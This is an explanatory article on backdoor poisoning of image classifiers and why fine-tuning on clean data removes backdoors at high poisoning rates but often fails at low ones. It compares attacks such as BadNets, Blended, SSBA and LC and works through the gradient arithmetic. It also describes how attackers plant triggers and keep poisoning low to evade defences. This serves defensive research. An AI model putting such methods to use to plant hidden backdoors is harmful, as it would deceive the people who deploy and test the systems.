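# Why fine-tuning removes neural backdoors at high poisoning rates but not at low ones

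## Backdoors, poisoning rates and fine-tuning on clean data

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a neural network give an attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In many attacks, the attacker plants altered examples in the training data. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. A common first defence is fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data. Fine-tuning often removes the backdoor when the poisoning rate was high, but often fails when the rate was low.

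### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the basic method. The attacker copies a random fraction of the training images, stamps a small mark (the trigger) on each copy, labels the copies with a class of the attacker's choice (the target class) and adds them to the training set. Training then runs as usual, adjusting the network's weights step by step to lower the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. On ordinary images, the loss falls as the network gets better at recognising what they show, but on a triggered picture of a truck labelled "airplane", recognising the truck raises the loss. The trigger appears on all the altered copies and nowhere else in the dataset, so the loss falls when the network learns to treat the trigger as evidence of an airplane.

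Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in a corner as the trigger. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network. They then poisoned a detector of American street signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network misclassified 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% without the attack. A customer who tests such a network on held-out images will see nothing wrong, because none of those images carries the trigger.

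### Six attacks

Backdoor attacks differ in what the trigger looks like and in what happens to the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker takes images from other classes, adds the trigger and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that relabelling requires access to the labelling process, and that a person who looks through the data is likely to notice the wrong labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily mislabelled images can be found. They hid 100 mislabelled images with triggers among 50,000, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images, and ranked the whole set by that classifier's loss. About 20 of the 100 were among the 300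 images with the highest loss.

Six attacks recur in the research on fine-tuning. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) ran all six in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, and the settings below are theirs unless stated otherwise.

BadNets, Blended, SSBA and WaNet appear there as dirty-label attacks. The BadNets trigger is a visible patch, here a checkerboard in the lower right corner. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) proposed Blended, which mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image. For an image x, a pattern k and a blend ratio α, the triggered image is α·k + (1 − α)·x; Min and colleagues use a Hello Kitty cartoon at α = 0.2. SSBA, the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), uses an encoder network to hide a text string in each image as invisible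 noise that differs from image to image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the picture slightly along a smooth distortion field instead of adding anything to it. The attacker also runs the training, and mixes in correctly labelled images with other distortions so that only the chosen distortion sets off the backdoor. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, therefore classes WaNet among the attacks that need control of training, while Min and colleagues count it as data poisoning.

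SIG and Label-Consistent (LC) are clean-label attacks. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, overlay target-class images with a weak signal, which in the SIG version is a horizontal sine wave. Clean-label attacks are difficult because the network can predict the correct label from the image content without learning the trigger. When Turner and colleagues stamped an ordinary patch on a quarter of the target class, the attack passed 50% success for only one choice of class. Their LC attack therefore first alters the target-class images to make them harder to classify while still looking right to a person, for example with adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes calculated to raise another classifier's loss. The network then relies on the trigger instead.

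Barni and colleagues needed more poison. On handwritten digits, their signal was a faint ramp of brightness, which they added to between 20% and 40% of the target class. The attack's success dropped rapidly below 20%. They also describe an upper limit, above which the network relies on the signal and fails to learn what the class really looks like. The attacker wants the network to predict the target class whenever the trigger is present, but still recognize the class without it.

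### What the defender has

The defender has the finished network and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, but not the trigger or the poisoned examples. The defender need not know which class is the target, or whether the network has a backdoor at all. In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, Min and colleagues give the defender 2% of the original training data, or 1,000 images. They concede that in some situations a defender will have no clean set.

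For what follows it helps to split the network in two. The feature extractor φ comprises all layers up to the last hidden representation, and turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features. The classifier is the final linear layer. It holds one list of weights for each class, and the score of class c is

s_c(x) = w_c·φ(x),

that is, each feature times its weight, added up. Written for all classes at once, the scores are w·φ(x), and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A triggered image of a truck goes to the target class t when w_t·φ(x) exceeds the score of every other class, trucks included. To break the backdoor the defender has to change w, or change the features that φ produces for triggered images, or both.

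The two basic tuning methods update different sets of weights. Full fine-tuning continues training on the clean set and updates all the weights in φ and w, with no extra penalty or reset. Linear probing freezes φ and trains only w, so a triggered image keeps the same features and only the classifier's weighting of them can change. Both methods minimise the ordinary classification loss on the defender's clean images, so neither trains the network on triggered images.

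Two percentages measure the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues define the ASR over images whose true class is not the target:

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where f is the network's prediction, T adds the trigger and y is the true label. The exclusion matters because a picture of an airplane that comes out as "airplane" is no evidence of a backdoor. A harmless network does not score exactly zero either. At 94% clean accuracy it errs on 6% of images, and if those errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the target class receives about 0.7%, assuming that the trigger itself causes no confusion. A defence has to do well on both measures, since one could also lower the ASR by ruining the network.

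### From rates to numbers of images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. The same poisoning rate means rather different things for the two kinds of attack.

| Poisoning rate | Triggered images | Dirty-label attack: share of images labelled as the target class that carry the trigger | Clean-label attack: share of the target class that carries the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
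| 20% | 10,000 | 67% | impossible |
| 10% | 5,000 | 50% | 100% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 33% | 50% |
| 1% | 500 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 5% | 5% |

In a dirty-label attack at 10%, the network sees as many triggered images under the target label as clean ones. At 1% there are ten clean images for every triggered one. A clean-label attack at 10% uses up the whole target class, which is why Min and colleagues cannot take LC any higher, and the network then never sees an untriggered example of that class. (Their counts are about 2% lower than these, because the defender's 1,000 images come out of the same 50,000.)

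Some papers give the poisoning rate as a share of the target class instead of the whole training set. Barni and colleagues, for example, poison 20% to 40% of the target class. Their digits dataset has ten classes of roughly equal size, so that is about 2% to 4% of all the training data.

### Why low rates matter, and why defenders fine-tune

An attacker who trains the network on a customer's behalf can use as much poison as they like, but one who can reach only the data usually cannot. Chen and colleagues consider an insider on a data-collection team who knows nothing about the network or the rest of the training set and can add a few images, or a few tens, without anyone noticing. They object that earlier work on poisoning often assumed rates such as 20%, which would mean thousands of images in a dataset of ordinary size. In their own face-recognition experiments, around 50 poisoned images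 in a training set of about 600,000, a poisoning rate of less than 0.01%, gave an ASR above 90%.

Attackers have other reasons to keep the poisoning rate low. Fewer poisoned images are harder for an inspector to find, and Gu and colleagues saw the error on clean digits grow as the poisoned share grew. An attack can also remain effective at a low rate. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Min and colleagues, the BadNets patch had an ASR of 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or about 250 images. Subtler triggers need more poisoned images. At the same rate, SSBA reached 50% and WaNet only 17%, before any defence.

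Fine-tuning is an attractive backdoor defence mostly because it is quick and needs no access to the original training run. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), an early study of this defence, reports that fine-tuning AlexNet, a well-known image network, took less than an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days. Fine-tuning also works on any architecture. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, a rival defence that finds and removes suspect neurons, has published code that works only on one type of layer, so Min and colleagues could not apply it directly to a Swin Transformer, an image network without such layers.

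Early results were mixed. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the ASR of a face-recognition backdoor from 100% to 0%, but that of a speech-recognition backdoor only from 77% to 44%, and that of a street-sign backdoor only from 99% to 92%. In the street-sign attack, the attacker had added a triggered copy of every training image, so half of the data was poisoned. A high poisoning rate therefore evidently doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor. This case is unusual, though, because the triggered signs had random wrong labels instead of a single target class, and any mistake on a triggered sign counted as a success for the attack.

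Min and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, both full fine-tuning and linear probing removed the backdoor at poisoning rates of 10% and above but mostly failed at lower ones. With a single target class, one might expect the opposite, because an association learned from 5,000 examples ought to be harder to remove than one learned from 250. Gu and colleagues had also found that the trigger worked more reliably on digits as the poisoned share rose. Yet fine-tuning worked at 10%, where poisoned images had outnumbered the defender's 1,000 clean ones by about five to one, and usually failed at 0.5%, where the clean images outnumbered the poisoned ones by about four to one.

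## How much of the backdoor survives fine-tuning at each poisoning rate

To find where fine-tuning stops working, Min and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on the CIFAR-10 dataset at poisoning rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5%. They used the BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC attacks, with LC only up to 10%.

How far fine-tuning changes a network depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Min and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for full fine-tuning, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for linear probing. Larger updates move the network further from its backdoored weights, but they also reduce clean accuracy, because 1,000 images cannot fully replace what the network learned from 49,000. The comparison therefore focuses on results with clean accuracy around 92%, two or three points below the 94% to 95% of most of these networks before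 tuning. When Min and colleagues write that fine-tuning fails, they mean that it fails without a larger loss of clean accuracy than this.

At poisoning rates of 10% and 20%, both methods removed the BadNets, Blended and SSBA backdoors. Linear probing brought the ASR below 5% for every attack and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. It did better than full fine-tuning on both measures, even though it changes only the last layer. At 5% and below, both methods failed against these three attacks. Against LC, both methods still worked at 5% but failed at 1%.

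Min and colleagues repeated the test on two larger networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes, for which they set the accuracy floor at 97%. They found the same difference between high and low poisoning rates each time, except in some SSBA results where the attack was weak from the start. The pattern is not specific to ResNet-18 or CIFAR-10, but all of these networks are convolutional, and the images in both datasets are only 32 pixels wide.

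### What remains at 1% and 0.5%

Min and colleagues give exact values for the two lowest rates.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR before tuning | ASR after linear probing | ASR after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 100% | 100% | 99.83% |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.07% |
| Blended | 1% | 98.12% | 98.98% | 82.36% |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.46% | 93.72% | 75.99% |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.54% | 82.39% | 30.16% |
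| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.20% | 51.67% | 12.69% |
| LC | 1% | 99.16% | 99.98% | 94.83% |
| LC | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.96% |

Average clean accuracy was 94.7% before tuning, 94.4% after linear probing and 92.6% after full fine-tuning.

Min and colleagues conclude that linear probing and full fine-tuning both "completely fail" at low poisoning rates. This is accurate for linear probing, which did not lower the ASR in any of the eight cases; in five, the ASR rose slightly. But it overstates the failure of full fine-tuning, which barely affected the BadNets and LC backdoors but reduced the ASR of Blended by about a sixth and that of SSBA at a 1% poisoning rate from 80% to 30%. A network that misclassifies three in ten triggered images is still unsafe to use, but fine-tuning had clearly weakened the backdoor.

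Min and colleagues attribute the low SSBA figure at 0.5% poisoning to the attack's weak start, since it worked on only half of the triggered images before fine-tuning. The kind of trigger also matters. At 1% poisoning, SSBA started at 80%, and fine-tuning still lowered it by 49 points, compared with 16 points for Blended and almost nothing for BadNets.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. In *SoK*, a large re-test of published backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran the BadNets attack ten times at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and applied every defence to each run. Clean accuracy hardly varied for most defences, but the ASR varied widely between runs for more than half of them. Wu and colleagues compared random selection of the images to poison with three other rules, such as picking the images that a clean network classified least confidently. The choice of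 rule noticeably affected the ASR at a poisoning rate of 1%, but most rules gave similar results at 10%. The difference between 94.83% and 99.96% for LC may therefore be chance, but the gap between BadNets and SSBA is much harder to explain that way.

### Why the ASR rises before it falls

For BadNets, Blended and SSBA, full fine-tuning left a lower attack success rate (ASR) at a 0.5% poisoning rate than at 1%, so fine-tuning does not always become less effective as the poisoning rate falls.

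Wu and colleagues saw this more clearly in BackdoorBench because they tested lower poisoning rates. They used 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% on CIFAR-10, which is between 50 and 5,000 triggered images, with a variant of ResNet-18. The defender had 5% of the training data, or 2,500 clean images. Without a defence, the ASR of most attacks rose with the poisoning rate. After fine-tuning, the ASR first rose and then fell sharply as the rate increased. Three defences that build on fine-tuning gave curves of a similar shape. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images before it tunes the rest. Neural Cleanse first reconstructs a likely trigger. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the network and then trains the original to imitate the copy.

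The hump is what one would expect if two effects work against each other. Write A₀(r) for the ASR before tuning at poisoning rate r, and S(r) for the fraction of it that survives. The ASR after tuning is then

A(r) = A₀(r) · S(r).

More poison makes the attack stronger, so A₀ rises with r. In the results at poisoning rates of 10% and above, fine-tuning removes nearly all of the backdoor, so S is close to zero. The product of A₀ and S is largest at some intermediate rate, because the network barely learns the backdoor at very low rates and fine-tuning removes it at high ones.

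Because the surviving ASR follows a hump rather than rising steadily as the poisoning rate falls, the attacker has a best rate, below which the attack itself fails. This rate differs between attacks, since subtler triggers need more poisoned images. In the experiments of Min and colleagues, the undefended ASR of WaNet was still 96% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 70% at 1%, whereas even 0.5% did not weaken BadNets. A defence that leaves an ASR of 10% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% has therefore achieved little against WaNet, whose undefended ASR at that rate is only 17%, but a great deal against BadNets.

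Records from training fit this account. Wu and colleagues counted how often a network trained under the Blended attack classified an image as labelled in one round of training but not in the next. The network forgot triggered images in this way more often at lower poisoning rates. On average, a triggered image affected the weights more than a clean one did, but at a 0.1% poisoning rate there were too few triggered images to dominate the updates.

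A backdoor with a lower initial ASR may also lose a larger share of it during fine-tuning. For SSBA, 38% of the original ASR survived full fine-tuning at a 1% poisoning rate, but only 25% survived at 0.5%. If 38% had survived at 0.5% too, the ASR there would have been 19% instead of 13%. One possible reason is that ASR measures only whether the target class gets the highest score. If the network has half-learned a trigger, the target class may win by a narrow margin on many images, so a small change in the weights is enough to change the prediction. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one attack at two poisoning rates.

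The most recent of these evaluations does not settle the shape of the curve. Abad and colleagues tested defences on CIFAR-100 at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. They did not test plain fine-tuning, and the closest method they tested was NAD, whose average ASR was 32%, 33%, 21% and 25% at the four rates. These averages show at most a slight peak at 1%, followed by a drop at 5% and a small rise at 20%. They also combine different attacks, including Narcissus, a clean-label attack that cannot poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100 because the dataset has 100 classes. The figures for 5% and 20% must therefore come from the other attacks. Narcissus was among the hardest attacks to remove, so its absence could account for much of the drop between 1% and 5%.

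### What moves the threshold

Fine-tuning does not always remove a backdoor planted at a 10% poisoning rate. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) compared their own defence with plain fine-tuning, using a default poisoning rate of 10%. They fine-tuned on 500 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The network was again ResNet-18. The table adds one attack, Trojan, in which the attacker designs a trigger to excite chosen neurons and then retrains the network around it.

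| Attack | CIFAR-10: ASR before | CIFAR-10: ASR after | Tiny ImageNet: ASR before | Tiny ImageNet: ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 100% | 2.16% | 99.89% | 99.26% |
| Blended | 99.62% | 70.27% | 99.70% | 1.02% |
| WaNet | 99.67% | 9.37% | 99.92% | 97.45% |
| Trojan | 100% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 3.45% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed BadNets but left most of Blended in place, whereas Min and colleagues removed both at this rate. On Tiny ImageNet the results are reversed for all four attacks, so no ranking of the attacks by how hard they are to remove holds across both datasets.

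#### Learning rate and accuracy

The learning rate is a likely reason for the disagreement over Blended. Zheng and colleagues used 0.005, half the lowest value that Min and colleagues tried for full fine-tuning, for 20 passes through the clean data. Clean accuracy on the Blended network fell by only 0.3 points, from 94.2% to 93.9%, which suggests that the tuning hardly changed the network. On the BadNets network, clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points and the tuning removed the backdoor. A defender willing to lose two points of accuracy on the Blended network might well have removed more of its backdoor.

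Sacrificing clean accuracy does not always remove the backdoor. The Trojan network on CIFAR-10 lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy and kept an ASR of 99.99%. Min and colleagues also gained little from a higher learning rate at low poisoning rates. It helped somewhat against Blended, but it lowered clean accuracy by more than they considered acceptable. The measured threshold therefore depends partly on how much accuracy loss is allowed, and two papers with different limits can report different outcomes for the same attack.

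#### The number of clean images

The three groups gave their defenders 500, 1,000 and 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images. Wu and colleagues used the most, two and a half times as many as Min and colleagues, and still found that ASR was highest at intermediate poisoning rates. Beyond that, the comparison is weak because the networks and training settings differ between the papers, and Min and colleagues varied the number of images only for their own improved defence, not for plain fine-tuning.

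The number of images per class may matter more than the total. On Tiny ImageNet, 1,000 images amount to five per class, while the 500 images on CIFAR-10 amount to 50 per class. Fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points on average and still left an average ASR of 56% over seven attacks. Fine-tuning on so few images per class may damage the network without reliably removing the backdoor. However, Tiny ImageNet also has larger images and a harder task, and Zheng and colleagues did not test these differences separately.

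#### How to count the poison

In the experiments of Min and colleagues, LC appears to have a lower threshold than the other attacks, but this may come from how they count the poisoning rate. At a rate of 5%, LC puts the trigger on half of the target class, while a dirty-label attack reaches that share only at 10%.

Measured this way, fine-tuning began to work against dirty-label attacks at a share between 33% and 50%, and against LC at a share between 10% and 50%. A common threshold between 33% and 50% would fit both.

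Another result from Zheng and colleagues is consistent with this. They also tested a version of BadNets in which the trigger shifts each class to the next one in the list, instead of sending every class to a single target. At a poisoning rate of 10%, this spreads the triggered images over all ten labels, so they make up only about 10% of the images under each label. A single-target attack produces about the same share under its target label at a poisoning rate of 1%. After fine-tuning, the version with shifted labels had an ASR of 61%, compared with 2% for the single-target version at the same overall poisoning rate and with the same defender settings.

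But the share of target-label images that carry the trigger cannot be the whole explanation. A Tiny ImageNet class has 500 training images, so a single-target BadNets attack at 10% adds roughly 10,000 triggered images to 500 clean ones, a share of about 95%, yet fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor. Wu and colleagues also report a higher threshold for LC than Min and colleagues do. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned networks with an LC backdoor, the neurons' response to triggered images changed far less at 5% than at 10%. They conclude that fine-tuning removes the backdoor only at the higher rate, even though half of the target class already carried the trigger at 5%.

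How the poisoning rate is counted matters even more when a dataset has many classes, because the same rate can describe a light attack on one dataset and the heaviest possible attack on another. Abad and colleagues point out that poisoning an entire class of CIFAR-100 poisons only 1% of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, 1% is a tenth of a class. ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes, so a clean-label attack there cannot get far beyond 0.1%.

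Few papers test enough poisoning rates to reveal a threshold. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates. Only about 5% of the papers tested a rate of 0.5%, and 10% tested a rate of 20%. A study that tests only 1% and 5% would miss both that fine-tuning succeeds at high rates and the point where subtler attacks fail without any defence.

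### Defences that get worse as the rate rises

Fine-tuning removes backdoors better at high poisoning rates than at low ones, which is not typical of backdoor defences. Abad and colleagues conclude that, across the methods they tested, robustness generally declines as the poisoning rate rises.

The clearest cases are defences that filter the training data. Wu and colleagues tested several, among them Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, which search each class for examples with unusual hidden features. In most cases the ASR after these defences rose steadily with the poisoning rate. They attribute this to filters missing more triggered images when there are more to find. Even a small share of missed images can be enough to keep the backdoor working. A filter that catches 95% of 5,000 triggered images leaves 250, and Min and colleagues found that the BadNets patch still had an ASR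 of 100% with about that many.

Abad and colleagues found the same trend on CIFAR-100. With Spectral Signatures, the average ASR was 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. Part of this rise must come from the attacks being stronger at higher rates. With BadExpert, a defence that they say fails to lower the ASR, the ASR rose from 67% to 99% over the same range, which gives a rough idea of the undefended attacks. By that comparison, Spectral Signatures also became less effective, lowering the ASR by about 25 points at 0.5% and about three at 20%.

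Unlearning defences identify suspicious training images and then train the network to forget them. As the poisoning rate rises, some of these defences work better and others worse. Wu and colleagues describe D-BR as selecting images by how sensitive they are to transformations, then applying a forgetting step. The ASR after D-BR mostly rose with the poisoning rate, which they attribute to poisoned images that the screening misses. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) selects images that the network fits unusually fast early in training. Against LC on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, none of the 500 images that ABL set aside for unlearning carried the trigger, and the backdoor remained. At 10%, all 500 carried the trigger. The two defences seem to differ because of how they find poisoned images. More poison gives D-BR more images to miss, but makes the early difference in loss that ABL relies on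 easier to see.

The two available comparisons for channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP) disagree. Zheng and colleagues proposed CLP, which uses no data. It estimates from the weights how strongly a small change in the input can affect each channel (the output of one filter) in a convolutional layer. It then removes channels whose value is far above the average for their layer, on the assumption that a channel that detects the trigger must be unusually sensitive. Zheng and colleagues tested CLP at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10% and found that the rate made little difference. The highest remaining ASR was about 10%, for the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues.

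The 1% and 10% rows in their table of these results are probably swapped. The 1% row nearly matches the figures they give elsewhere for 10%, and they report the worst clean-label result at 1% in the text but at 10% in the table. A swap would change which rate was hardest for CLP, but not the conclusion that the ASR stayed low at all three rates.

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the ASR after CLP increased with the poisoning rate in most cases. They suggest that more neurons take part in the backdoor at higher rates, which makes it difficult to remove them all without harming clean accuracy. The two groups tested different ranges of rates, which may explain some of the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues started at 1%, where every attack they tested had an ASR above 80% without a defense. Wu and colleagues started at 0.1%, where some attacks hardly work, so part of the increase they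 saw may reflect stronger attacks rather than weaker pruning.

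## Why clean images barely change the response to the trigger

The defender's images don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor only as a side effect of learning from clean images. For linear probing, which changes only the classifier, a short calculation gives the exact size of this effect.

### One step of linear probing

For each clean image x_i, the network converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class k is

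p_ik = exp(s_k(x_i)) / Σ_c exp(s_c(x_i)).

Let y_ik be 1 if k is the correct class of the image and 0 otherwise. The usual classification loss is −log p for the correct class, averaged over the N clean images. It approaches zero as the correct class gets a probability close to 1. The gradient of the loss is its slope with respect to the weights, and for the weights w_k of class k it equals −(1/N) Σ_i (y_ik − p_ik) φ(x_i). Training moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

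w_k ← w_k + (η/N) Σ_i (y_ik − p_ik) φ(x_i).

Now take a triggered image x′. Its score for class k is w_k·φ(x′), and linear probing leaves φ(x′) as it was. The step therefore changes the score by

Δs_k(x′) = (η/N) Σ_i (y_ik − p_ik) φ(x_i)·φ(x′).

Because the score is a linear function of the weights, this is exact at any learning rate. (If each class also has a constant bias, the only difference is an extra 1 added to each product φ(x_i)·φ(x′).)

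Each clean image contributes its leftover error multiplied by its feature similarity to the triggered image. The leftover error, y_ik − p_ik, is how far the network's probability for the clean image still is from the correct answer. The feature similarity, φ(x_i)·φ(x′), is large when the two images strongly activate the same features. If either quantity is zero for every clean image, the step does not change the network's response to the triggered image.

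The sign of the change matters too. The network calls a triggered truck an airplane as long as its "airplane" score leads its "truck" score, and one step changes that lead by

(η/N) Σ_i [(y_i,airplane − p_i,airplane) − (y_i,truck − p_i,truck)] φ(x_i)·φ(x′).

In ResNet-18, the final features are averages of non-negative values, so the feature similarity cannot be negative. A clean truck therefore always reduces the lead or leaves it unchanged, while a clean airplane always increases it, so the defender's target-class images weaken the defence. If triggered images share more features with clean airplanes than with clean trucks, linear probing can strengthen the backdoor. That may be why the ASR rose slightly after linear probing in five of the eight low-rate cases that Min and colleagues measured.

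An example with invented numbers shows how the two quantities combine. Suppose the "airplane" score of a triggered truck leads its "truck" score by 8, and the defender has 1,000 clean images, 100 of them trucks, and a learning rate of 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, we count only the trucks and assume the network splits its probability for each one between "truck" and "airplane". If "airplane" gets 20%, the square bracket is −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. With a feature similarity of 10, one step changes the lead by 0.5/1,000 × 100 × (−0.4) × 10 = −0.2.

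| Illustration | "Airplane" probability on clean trucks | Feature similarity | Change in lead per step | Steps to remove a lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 10 | −0.2 | 40 |
| Less leftover error | 1% | 10 | −0.01 | 800 |
| Less feature similarity | 20% | 0.5 | −0.01 | 800 |
| Less of both | 1% | 0.5 | −0.0005 | 16,000 |

The step counts are too low because they assume the leftover error stays constant, but it shrinks during training. In batches of 128 images, the size Min and colleagues use, one pass through 1,000 images takes eight steps, so even the 16,000 steps in the last row would require 2,000 passes.

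### Weight decay and large learning rates

Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies the classifier's weights, and therefore all the class scores of a triggered image, by 1 − ηλ. The order of the scores does not change, so the predicted class stays the same. Weight decay can help remove the backdoor only indirectly, because lower scores make the network less confident about clean images and so raise the training loss on them.

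At ordinary strengths, weight decay shrinks the weights very little. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images with weight decay λ = 0.0001 and learning rate η = 0.01. Their 100 passes in batches of 256 come to about 1,000 steps, which would shrink the weights by about 0.1%. With momentum, a common setting that carries earlier updates forward, the figure would be about 1%. Fine-tuning with an explicit penalty on the size of all the weights weakened backdoors to some extent, but the suitable strength varied between attacks, and removing a backdoor completely usually reduced clean accuracy a lot.

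A larger learning rate makes each step proportionally larger, but the steps still shrink as the remaining error does, unless the rate is so large that the weights overshoot. The network then makes new mistakes on clean images, the next step has to correct them, and the weights keep moving. This lowers clean accuracy, as Min and colleagues found when they raised the learning rate at low poisoning rates.

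### What full fine-tuning adds

Full fine-tuning also changes the features, so no exact formula of this kind exists. For small steps, the change in the score is approximately

Δs_k(x′) ≈ (η/N) Σ_i Σ_c (y_ic − p_ic) G_kc(x′, x_i),

where G_kc(x′, x_i) = ∇s_k(x′)·∇s_c(x_i) multiplies two gradients, taken over all the weights in the network. It is large when the weight changes that raise the class-c score of the clean image also raise the class-k score of the triggered one. For the classifier's weights alone, G_kc is just φ(x_i)·φ(x′) when c = k and zero otherwise. The earlier layers add further terms, because clean and triggered images pass through the same filters even if they end up with quite different features.

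Clean images therefore have more ways to disturb a backdoor in full fine-tuning. This agrees with the results at low poisoning rates, where full fine-tuning reduced the ASR of SSBA and Blended and linear probing did not. But the leftover error still multiplies every term. If the network already gives the correct class of every tuning image a probability of 1, the gradient is zero and neither method changes the weights, apart from weight decay. (Batch normalisation is a partial exception. Networks such as ResNet-18 keep running averages of their activations, and full fine-tuning normally updates these whatever the error.)

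### The argument that the network already fits the clean images

Wu and colleagues suggest that a network trained at a moderate poisoning rate has so little error left on clean images that fine-tuning on some of them hardly changes its weights. At a high rate, more error remains, and fine-tuning changes the weights a lot. They offer this as one possible reason the ASR after fine-tuning rises and then falls as the poisoning rate grows.

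To check this, they measured how accurately networks with an LC backdoor classified the 2,500 tuning images before any tuning. Accuracy was 99% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 92% at 10%. These accuracies set a minimum for the leftover error. When a network misclassifies an image, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the leftover error on that class is at least 0.5. The average over all the tuning images was therefore at least 0.005 at the 5% rate and at least 0.04 at the 10% rate. Images that the network classified correctly but without much confidence would raise the averages above these minimums.

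But this comparison may hold only for LC. At 10%, every airplane in the training set carries the trigger, so the network probably recognises untriggered airplanes poorly. If all the additional errors were on airplanes, the LC network at 10% misclassified about 70% of the clean airplanes among the tuning images. Wu and colleagues do not break the 92% down by class, so this is an inference.

Results from other clean-label attacks support this. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments at a poisoning rate of 10%, networks with the two clean-label backdoors had a test accuracy of about 84.5%, compared with 92% to 94% for the other eight attacks. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) also reports 84.5% for SIG. Wu and colleagues report 93.65% for the same architecture without poison. The shortfall is about nine percentage points, and airplanes make up a tenth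 of the test images, so these networks probably recognised hardly any airplanes without the trigger. In Zhu and colleagues' study, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of both networks to about 90.4% and reduced their ASRs from nearly 100% to 11% and 6%.

Correcting these errors would not obviously weaken the backdoor. In the classifier, correcting errors on clean airplanes raises the "airplane" score of any image that shares features with them, including a triggered truck. If the features are non-negative, this would initially strengthen the backdoor. Full fine-tuning probably weakened it by changing the features instead, which would be consistent with the large changes in neuron activations that Wu and colleagues saw at 10%.

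#### Clean accuracy in dirty-label attacks

In a dirty-label attack, the network still trains on thousands of airplane images without the trigger at all of these poisoning rates. If Wu and colleagues' explanation also covers these attacks, clean accuracy should be noticeably lower at the rates where fine-tuning works than at those where it fails. Min and colleagues report their networks' test accuracy before tuning.

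| Attack | 1% poisoning | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.52% | 94.09% | 93.11% | 92.80% |
| Blended | 95.13% | 94.91% | 94.36% | 94.21% |
| SSBA | 94.83% | 94.54% | 94.34% | 93.47% |
| WaNet | 90.71% | 91.14% | 90.86% | 90.12% |
| LC | 94.33% | 94.45% | not reported | impossible |

As the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 10%, accuracy on clean test images fell by 1.4 points for BadNets, 0.8 for Blended and 0.5 for SSBA, and rose slightly for WaNet. Fine-tuning began to work against the first three between 5% and 10%. Over that range, the share of clean images misclassified rose by only 0.2 to 1.0 points, from 5.5% to 5.7% for SSBA and from 5.9% to 6.9% for BadNets. Such small differences seem unlikely to decide whether a backdoor survives.

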